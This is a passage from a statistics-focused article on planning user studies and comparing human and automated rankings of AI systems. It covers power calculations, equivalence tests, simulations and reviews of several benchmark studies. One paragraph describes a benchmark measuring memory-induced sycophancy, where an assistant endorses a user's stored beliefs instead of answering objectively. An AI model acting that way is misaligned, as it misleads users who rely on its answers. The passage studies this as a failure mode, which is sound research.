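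Planning should start from the smallest difference that would change a decision. A designer might consider a ranking worth building if it raises the average rating for ease of comparison by at least half a point, which would happen if half the users rated it one point higher. The study then needs enough people to detect a half-point difference, regardless of the difference an earlier study observed. Earlier data are useful only for estimating the standard deviation of the differences, which was between 1.3 and 1.7 in the three panels.

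| Smallest gain that matters | People needed, standard deviation 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 150 | 200 | 255 |
| 0.5 points | 55 | 75 | 95 |
| 1 point | 16 | 20 | 25 |

With 26 people, Lakkaraju and colleagues could reliably detect a gain of about one point, but not half a point.

Many recent user studies of AI are small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 51% of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, which averaged 95 participants and ranged from 3 to 680.

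Researchers who do calculate a sample size often take the effect size from a convention. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested conversational help with AI explanations, recruited 320 people to detect a "medium" effect of f = 0.25 (f measures how far apart group averages are, relative to the spread within groups). *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), on predictive policing, used the same value and described it as the default. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) did the same for some of its hypotheses, but for others it called d = 0.25 medium, when the usual convention for d is 0.5. The same difference is unlikely to matter equally in all these settings.

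*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) assigned 200 people, about 50 per group, to explanations that were correct 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the time. This gave 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in participants' accuracy. Because the target is in percentage points, readers can judge whether it is small enough, which is much harder with an effect size such as f = 0.25.

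### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also tends to make significant results overstate the true preference. Card and colleagues give an example in which 65% of all users prefer dialogue system B to system A. A study with 100 participants would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 participants would do so only about 30% of the time. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, at least 18 of the 25 (72%) must choose B, so every significant result in B's favour would overstate the true preference. With 100 participants, 61 are enough, so a significant result can also fall below 65%.

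The same happens with ease ratings. Suppose the true gain from a ranking is 0.3 points, and the differences have the same standard deviation as under drop-to-zero. With 26 people, the measured gain must reach about 0.59 points to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Only about one study in six would reach this, and the average gain measured in those studies would be roughly 0.7 points, more than twice the true gain.

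Lakkaraju and colleagues used a more lenient threshold, a one-sided p-value below 0.10, which lowers the required gain to about 0.37 points. If the true gain were only 0.3, the average gain reported by studies that passed this threshold would still be nearly 0.6, so the published gain of 0.54 is about what one would expect from a successful small study. This doesn't prove that the published figure is inflated, but someone who planned a larger study around 0.54 could easily recruit too few people.

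With a more lenient significance threshold, published estimates are less exaggerated because more studies pass, but there are also more false positives. Publishing every result with its interval, significant or not, removes the selection that causes the exaggeration. A larger sample reduces the exaggeration because estimates close to the true effect are more likely to be significant.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

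The gain in ease for fairness was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval extended up to 1.06 points, so a large gain from rankings is still possible.

To support a claim of no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, such as half a point in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests, one against a true difference below −0.5 and the other against one above 0.5. If both are significant at the 5% level, she can conclude that the difference is too small to matter. Equivalently, she can check whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. For fairness, that interval runs from −0.17 to 0.94, so the study did not establish whether there was a benefit. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and no true difference, she would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

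A non-inferiority test checks only whether one display is worse than another by more than a set margin. It suits a display that is quicker to use but might cause more mistakes. The researcher could call the ranking acceptable if people's accuracy with it is at most 10 percentage points lower than with graphs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* planned such tests with a margin of 0.10 and calculated a power of 89% for true differences near zero. The margin needs to be fixed in advance because a researcher who sets it after seeing the results could choose one just wide enough to include her confidence interval.

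Equivalence tests can also show that a correlation is negligible. *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs*, a study of collectible card games, treated Spearman correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 as negligible. One bootstrap interval, from −0.003 to 0.155, fell entirely within those limits. The value-halved correlation of 0.14 is similarly small, but its interval covers most of the possible range. Even if the true correlation were zero, a researcher would need about 210 systems for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within the same limits. Researchers are therefore unlikely to be able to show that people's rankings and a robustness score are unrelated, and a low correlation from a few systems is a reason to collect more data rather than to conclude that the score is useless.

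Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that two judges are equally good. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an automated judge of spoken conversations with human raters. It counted the judge as equal to another human rater on seven of eight qualities because the intervals for the human–human and judge–human correlations overlapped. But for the handling of accents, the human–human correlation was 0.08, and the interval for the judge–human correlation ran from −0.12 to 0.17. Both correlations could be zero, in which case the intervals would overlap because the human raters agreed neither with one another nor with the judge. Reporting the human–human correlation and an equivalence test on the difference between the two correlations would prevent this misreading.

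### Generalizing to new people, systems and perturbations

To draw conclusions beyond the people and systems in the study, the researcher can use a model with random effects. A random effect treats the participants, for example, as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much members of that population differ. If participants grade how badly each system copes with each perturbation, one such model is

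grade = α + (β + b_person + b_perturbation) × score + u_person + v_system + error

α is the average grade if scores are centred on zero, and β is how strongly grades follow the automated score on average. The two b terms let this relationship vary between people and between perturbations. The term u_person allows for harsh and lenient graders, and v_system allows for systems that people consistently judge better or worse than their scores imply. Without v_system, the model would count 26 people's shared opinion of one system as 26 separate pieces of evidence. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns of the same mistake with speech data, where treating several recordings from one speaker as independent makes intervals too narrow.

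A simpler calculation shows why extra people soon stop helping. Suppose everyone judges every system under every perturbation, and the outcome is agreement with the automated score on a scale from 0 to 1. If people, systems and perturbations vary independently, and other noise is small, then the standard error (SE) of the average agreement is given by

SE² = σ²_people/m + σ²_systems/n + σ²_perturbations/k

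where m, n and k are the numbers of people, systems and perturbations, and each σ is a standard deviation. The table assumes that all three standard deviations are 0.2.

| People | Systems | Perturbations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 20 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 26 | 6 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 26 | 20 | 10 | 0.09 |

Recruiting 974 more people improves precision less than adding 14 systems, and much less than adding eight perturbations. The three standard deviations are invented and real ones would differ, but the smallest sample usually limits precision.

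Two perturbations are too few to estimate how much agreement varies between perturbations. A researcher who has only two should analyse each separately and limit her conclusions to those two. The later edition of the 2025 study defines six, but three apply only to systems that take images, so she would have to design more, for example by doubling a price, repeating the previous day's price or swapping two days' prices. The perturbations should differ in more than strength if she wants to make claims about recording errors in general.

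### A simulation for choosing the numbers

No simple formula covers a study in which people rank different subsets of systems under several perturbations. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, in which a computer invents data with a known effect, analyses them as planned and counts how often the analysis finds the effect. Their simulations take only minutes on a laptop. For a test of agreement, each simulated participant can judge a system by

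perceived growth = a × score + √(1 − a²) × shared opinion + 2 × personal noise

The computer draws the score and the shared opinion once for each system, and the personal noise separately for each person and system, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constant a is the correlation between the score and what participants have in common. With a = 0.9, two participants' judgements have a correlation of 0.20 and one participant's judgements have a correlation of 0.40 with the score, as in the earlier example of 26 people (converting the judgements to ranks lowers both values slightly). The researcher then proceeds as follows:

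1. Choose the numbers of people, systems and perturbations, and the weakest agreement that would still make the automated ranking useful.
2. Draw the scores and judgements. Add noise to the automated score if repeated runs have shown it to be unstable, and let a vary between perturbations.
3. Convert the judgements to rankings, build the consensus, and run the planned test and interval.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction.
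5. Change one sample size at a time, and compare the gain in power with the cost.

The researcher should record the interval's average width as well as the power, because a significant correlation is of little use if its interval runs from 0.1 to 0.95. She should also set a to zero and check that only about 5% of runs are significant. If many more are, the planned test is probably treating repeated judgements of the same systems as independent.

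The results are reliable only if the assumed amounts of variation are realistic. Card and colleagues point out that a simulation in which all raters are identical can overestimate power. Their simulation of rating studies needed seven inputs, including how much raters and items varied and how much the difference between systems changed from one rater or item to another. Published papers rarely reported these values, so the researchers estimated them from several large datasets. Anyone planning a study of rankings should therefore try pessimistic values as well as likely ones.

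### What a pilot of 26 people can do

A pilot with 26 people can supply some of those inputs. Under drop-to-zero, the differences in ease had a standard deviation of 1.45, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.0, so detecting a half-point difference could require from 45 to 130 people. Planning with a higher standard deviation, such as 1.7, is safer than using the pilot's estimate, and gives a sample of 95 people.

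Pilots are even better for finding unclear questions. If one user in ten misreads the direction of a scale, there is a 94% chance that at least one of 26 participants will. The researcher will notice only if she asks people to explain their answers, so she should interview at least some of them. She can also time the tasks, as *Explanation Navigator* did in its pilot, and see how many people fail the attention checks. The predictive-policing study recruited 209 people and kept 180. At that rate, she would have to recruit about 87 people to keep 75.

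Twenty-six people are also enough to test whether participants agree with one another. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) planned its sample to detect a Kendall's W of 0.10, which required 37 people to rank four options or 30 to rank five. By the same method, 26 people ranking six systems give about 80% power to detect an average correlation of only 0.1 between participants. If a pilot of this size finds no sign of agreement, the participants agree at most weakly on an order that the automated ranking could match, and the researcher should find out why before paying for a larger study.

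## What other comparisons of human and automated rankings have found

In other studies, people's judgments and automated scores range from almost perfect agreement to nearly opposite results, partly because researchers asked people to do different things. People may choose between the outputs of two systems, judge how visible a disturbance is without seeing any system's output, or do the task themselves so that researchers can compare the systems' answers with theirs. Only the first of these tasks produces a human ranking of systems.

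### People choose between systems

Many conversational assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured two ways this goes wrong. In cross-domain leakage, a stored fact influences an unrelated answer, such as when a memory of the user's schooling distorts advice about her health. In memory-induced sycophancy, the assistant supports a stored belief instead of answering objectively. A language model judged each response, and a tested model failed an item if at least one of its three responses was bad enough.

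The researchers tested 18 models and asked six people to judge eight of them. Using a Bradley–Terry model, they found correlations between the human and automated results of −0.90 for leakage and −0.88 for sycophancy. The correlations are presumably negative because a good model has a high preference score and a low failure rate, so these figures mean close agreement.

With eight models and no ties, Spearman's formula cannot give either published value (0.884 or 0.896). The nearest possible values are 0.881 and 0.905. The published values are probably Pearson correlations of the scores, which one extreme model can strongly affect. On sycophancy, 12 of the 18 models failed more than 95% of the items, while GPT-5.2 failed 59%. If GPT-5.2 was among the eight, it could account for much of the correlation.

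*CineRecon* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents rebuild short videos as editable 3D scenes. The automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared frames from the original and the reconstruction against a checklist of objects, actions and camera movements. Human raters saw part of the original and two anonymous reconstructions, and chose the better match or said there was no clear difference. They made 1,440 comparisons covering 12 models.

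The researchers calculated two win rates for each model from the same comparisons, one using the human choices and one using the automated scores. The two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Both put Claude Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second, but they shared only three of their top four models. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the 12 models, so it judged its own work. It gave itself the second-lowest overall score, which shows no obvious favouritism.

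Two rankings with a correlation of 0.95 can still differ a lot on similar models. In the benchmark's overall scores, first place is almost 13 points ahead of second on a 100-point scale, but fourth to eighth place are all within about 4 points of each other. If people ranked the other seven models exactly as the benchmark does and put these five in random order within those places, the expected Spearman correlation would still be 0.93. If they reversed the five, it would be 0.86. Someone choosing among those five models therefore learns very little from the 0.95.

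CineRecon scores the quality of a reconstruction and PersistBench counts failures, so neither measures robustness to perturbations. An irrelevant memory is a kind of perturbation, but a robustness score would subtract each model's failure rate without memories from its failure rate with them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that turning memories off greatly reduced sycophancy, but they suggest that models have some baseline level of it. A model that is sycophantic without memories would therefore score poorly on PersistBench even if memories hardly affected it.

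### People judge the disturbed inputs

An adversarial attack alters an image so that a classifier, a model that names the object in the image, gets it wrong. Attackers usually don't want people to notice the change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice the changes made by six attacks that recolour images or alter them with image generators. Each of 346 people rated 50 unmodified photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real), giving about 34,600 ratings in total.

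People noticed the changes easily. The researchers had decided to count altered and real images as equivalent if their average ratings differed by 0.2 points or less, but the smallest difference for any attack was 1.1 points.

The researchers also scored the attacks with seven automated measures of image quality and used a Borda count to combine the results into one ranking. The table compares the two rankings, where rank 1 is the most realistic. The number of images is calculated from each attack's published success rate.

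| Attack | Average human rating | Human rank | Automated rank | d² | Images produced (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 240 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 420 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 910 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 6 | 1 | 25 | 2,730 |

The squared differences add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 64/35 = −0.83. The attack that people found easiest to spot scored best on the automated measures. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on such measures alone.

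Some of this reversal may arise because some attacks have far fewer images than others, since an attack produced an image only when it fooled the classifier. One of the seven measures, the Fréchet distance between two sets of images, tends to be too large when there are few images, and it ranks the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. The kernel distance, designed to avoid this bias, has a correlation of 0.43 with the human ranking. That figure is very uncertain with only six attacks, but it suggests that the combined score exaggerates the disagreement between the automated and human rankings.

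The human ranking also depends on how one uses the ratings. A different group of people judged each attack, and their ratings of unmodified photographs varied with the altered images they saw alongside them. Unmodified photographs averaged 1.03 in the Natural Color Fool group and 0.59 in the AdvPP group, where the changes were harder to see. If one ranks the attacks by the difference between the average ratings of unmodified and altered images, ACA overtakes SemanticAdv and the correlation with the automated ranking becomes −0.94. Researchers who have separate groups grade forecasters should therefore include the same reference system in every group.

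These ratings rank attacks, so they can't show whether people would agree with a ranking of classifiers. But a similar design could test Lakkaraju and colleagues' explanation for their weak result under value-halved, which is that people find a halved price harder to identify than a zero. Researchers could show people price series with and without each error and ask whether the data contain a mistake. If people detect halved prices as reliably as zeros, the explanation is probably wrong.

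### People do the task themselves

People can also provide a standard for robustness by taking the same test as the models. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 people online for *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories for it. The researchers applied 14 corruptions, such as blur and noise, at strengths from barely visible to a complete loss of visual information. They collected about 70,000 answers for corrupted images and gave 21 classifiers the same task.

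They then drew curves of accuracy against the strength of the corruption and compared each model with people:

human-relative index = 1 − (area by which the human curve exceeds the model's curve) / (area under the human curve)

If human accuracy averages 0.80 over all strengths and the model's shortfall averages 0.20, the index is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Doing better than people at some strengths doesn't offset the model's shortfall at others, so the index reaches 1 only if the model is never less accurate than people. Under two kinds of noise that Shen and colleagues describe in detail, none of the 21 models scored 1.

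The study also found that perturbations that look the same to people can affect models differently. Human accuracy fell similarly under four types of random noise, but most models came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. Participants who are told only that a perturbation is "noise" could therefore be judging robustness to a different type of noise from the one used to produce the automated ranking.

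Shen and colleagues measured whether models are as accurate as people, but a model could match human accuracy and still make different mistakes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust classifiers strongly disagreed, for example with one favouring "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people took part, and ten of them chose between the two labels for each image.

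On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The average across all four had to be about 50%, because every human choice that matches one classifier in a pair contradicts the other. The main finding is that no classifier matched people much more often than the others did, whereas in a simulation, a classifier whose preferences matched people's reached about 86% to 88%.

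The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to attacks. These results are more informative because the researchers did not use these models to create the images. The models matched people's choices between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine participants 85.9% of the time, so every model was well below the level that human consistency allows. Even two people agreed more often (81.3%) than a model and a person did (67.3% on average).

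Reznik and colleagues then checked whether the more robust of the 17 models agreed more with people. They compared two measures of this agreement with model size, accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. The six Spearman correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. Only the two correlations with accuracy under attack involve robustness, and 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.36 to 0.59. All the models also came from the top of the leaderboard, and a narrow range of robustness tends to make a correlation harder to detect.

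Accuracy under attack also differs from the growth in error that defines robustness in the forecasting example. Under attack, the accuracy of a large Swin classifier fell from 79.6% to 58.9%, while that of a small ConvNeXt classifier fell from 73.4% to 55.1%. The Swin classifier was more accurate under attack, but its accuracy dropped further, by 20.7 points compared with 18.3. A participant who saw both pairs of numbers could reasonably rank either classifier as more robust.

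*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, used a larger sample of models, 144 in all, each trained for vision. It took their existing scores from BrainScore, a library that compares models with recorded human behaviour and brain activity, and tested their accuracy under attacks of three strengths. A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attack, a correlation of only about 0.24, and practically none under the two stronger ones. With 144 models, these results make a strong overall relationship unlikely, at least among models like these.

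However, Hoak and colleagues had to exclude an important group, seven models that imitate an early stage of biological vision, because the attack software could not run on them. Earlier work had reported that such models were unusually robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect it overestimated their robustness.

Some benchmarks correlated positively with robustness and others negatively. Models that responded to texture more like biological vision, or that relied more on shape, tended to be more robust. But the researchers calculated 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three attack strengths), and about 16 of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The result for texture and shape may well be real, but it should be tested on models that weren't used to find it.

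### Large gaps or the same question

The table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated with Fisher's transformation, for the main correlations. The signs of the correlations from Pulipaka and colleagues are reversed so that positive values mean agreement.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Number compared | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human and automated choices between models | 12 | 0.95 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
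| Pulipaka and colleagues | Human judgements and leakage failures | 8 | 0.90 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Human judgements and sycophancy failures | 8 | 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.98 |
| Reznik and colleagues | Agreement with people and model properties (highest of six) | 17 | 0.15 | −0.36 to 0.59 |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Human ratings of attacks and image-quality measures | 6 | −0.83 | −0.99 to 0.13 |

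One possible explanation is that people and automated methods agree when systems differ a lot and their failures are easy to see. The video benchmark fits this explanation because its best and worst models are far apart and a missing car or a motionless goalkeeper is obvious. The forecasting study also fits, because its scores were more spread out under drop-to-zero, where the correlation was 0.91, than under value-halved, where it was 0.14.

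However, the ratings of adversarial images suggest that large, visible differences are not enough for people and automated measures to agree. People easily saw the changes, and the attacks' average ratings ranged from −0.52 to −1.69. When the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 50 participants for three of the attacks, the average ratings typically varied by only 0.02 to 0.04 points. The combined automated measures still put the attacks in nearly the opposite order. The sycophancy results don't fit well either, because most models had almost the same failure rate but the correlation was nearly as high as for leakage, though the choice of eight models could explain that.

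A better explanation may be that agreement is high when people and the automated method assess the same property of the same material. In the two benchmarks with high correlations, the automated judge scored the same kind of output that people saw, based on similar faults. The comparisons of image classifiers instead tested whether robustness correlates with resemblance to people, and a model could have one without the other.

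Fazlija and colleagues provide a small test of this explanation. They gave the language model GPT-4o instructions based on the participants' and had it rate the same kinds of images on the same scale. The order of the six attacks by its average ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the human order, compared with −0.83 for the combined image-quality measures. The attacks and the gaps between them were the same in both comparisons, so the gaps can't explain the difference. Still, six attacks are very few, and GPT-4o was far from a reliable substitute for people, since it recognised only 29% of AdvPP's images as modified.

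The explanations are compatible. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the question the same while varying the gap between the models' scores. For example, they could calculate pairwise accuracy separately for pairs of models with similar scores and pairs with very different scores.

The forecasting study resembles the two benchmarks in this respect if its graphs showed participants the errors that the method uses to calculate its score. High agreement would then be the normal result, and the 0.14 under value-halved would need explaining. This is only an analogy, because none of the six other studies asked people to rank systems by robustness.

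### Who benefits from high agreement

Researchers who build a benchmark have a reason to want its automated scores to agree with human rankings, because agreement makes the scores more credible. They also make many choices that affect agreement, including which models people compare, how they instruct the automated judge and which correlation they report. Trying several versions and reporting the one with the highest agreement can inflate the result without inventing data. Suppose the true correlation is 0.70 and researchers try five versions of a judge, each on a different random set of eight models. The highest of the five correlations would typically be about 0.88. If they used the same eight models every time, the results would be more alike and the inflation smaller.

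Nothing in the two benchmark papers shows that this happened, and Wang and colleagues report the mismatch in the top four. But both they and Pulipaka and colleagues were evaluating their own benchmarks, so their correlations, including Wang and colleagues' 0.95, are weaker evidence than the same figures from an independent group would be.

Researchers can also have an incentive to find low agreement. Fazlija and colleagues offer a framework for collecting human ratings, which is more useful if automated measures fail. A paper that claims robust classifiers don't see as people do also has a clearer message if agreement is low. Both groups published their human ratings and analysis code, so readers can check whether other reasonable analysis choices would change the result.

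A developer can reduce the problem by finalizing the judge's instructions, the list of models and the measure of agreement before collecting human judgements. Testing the finished judge on models released later is even better, because nobody could have adjusted the judge to fit them.
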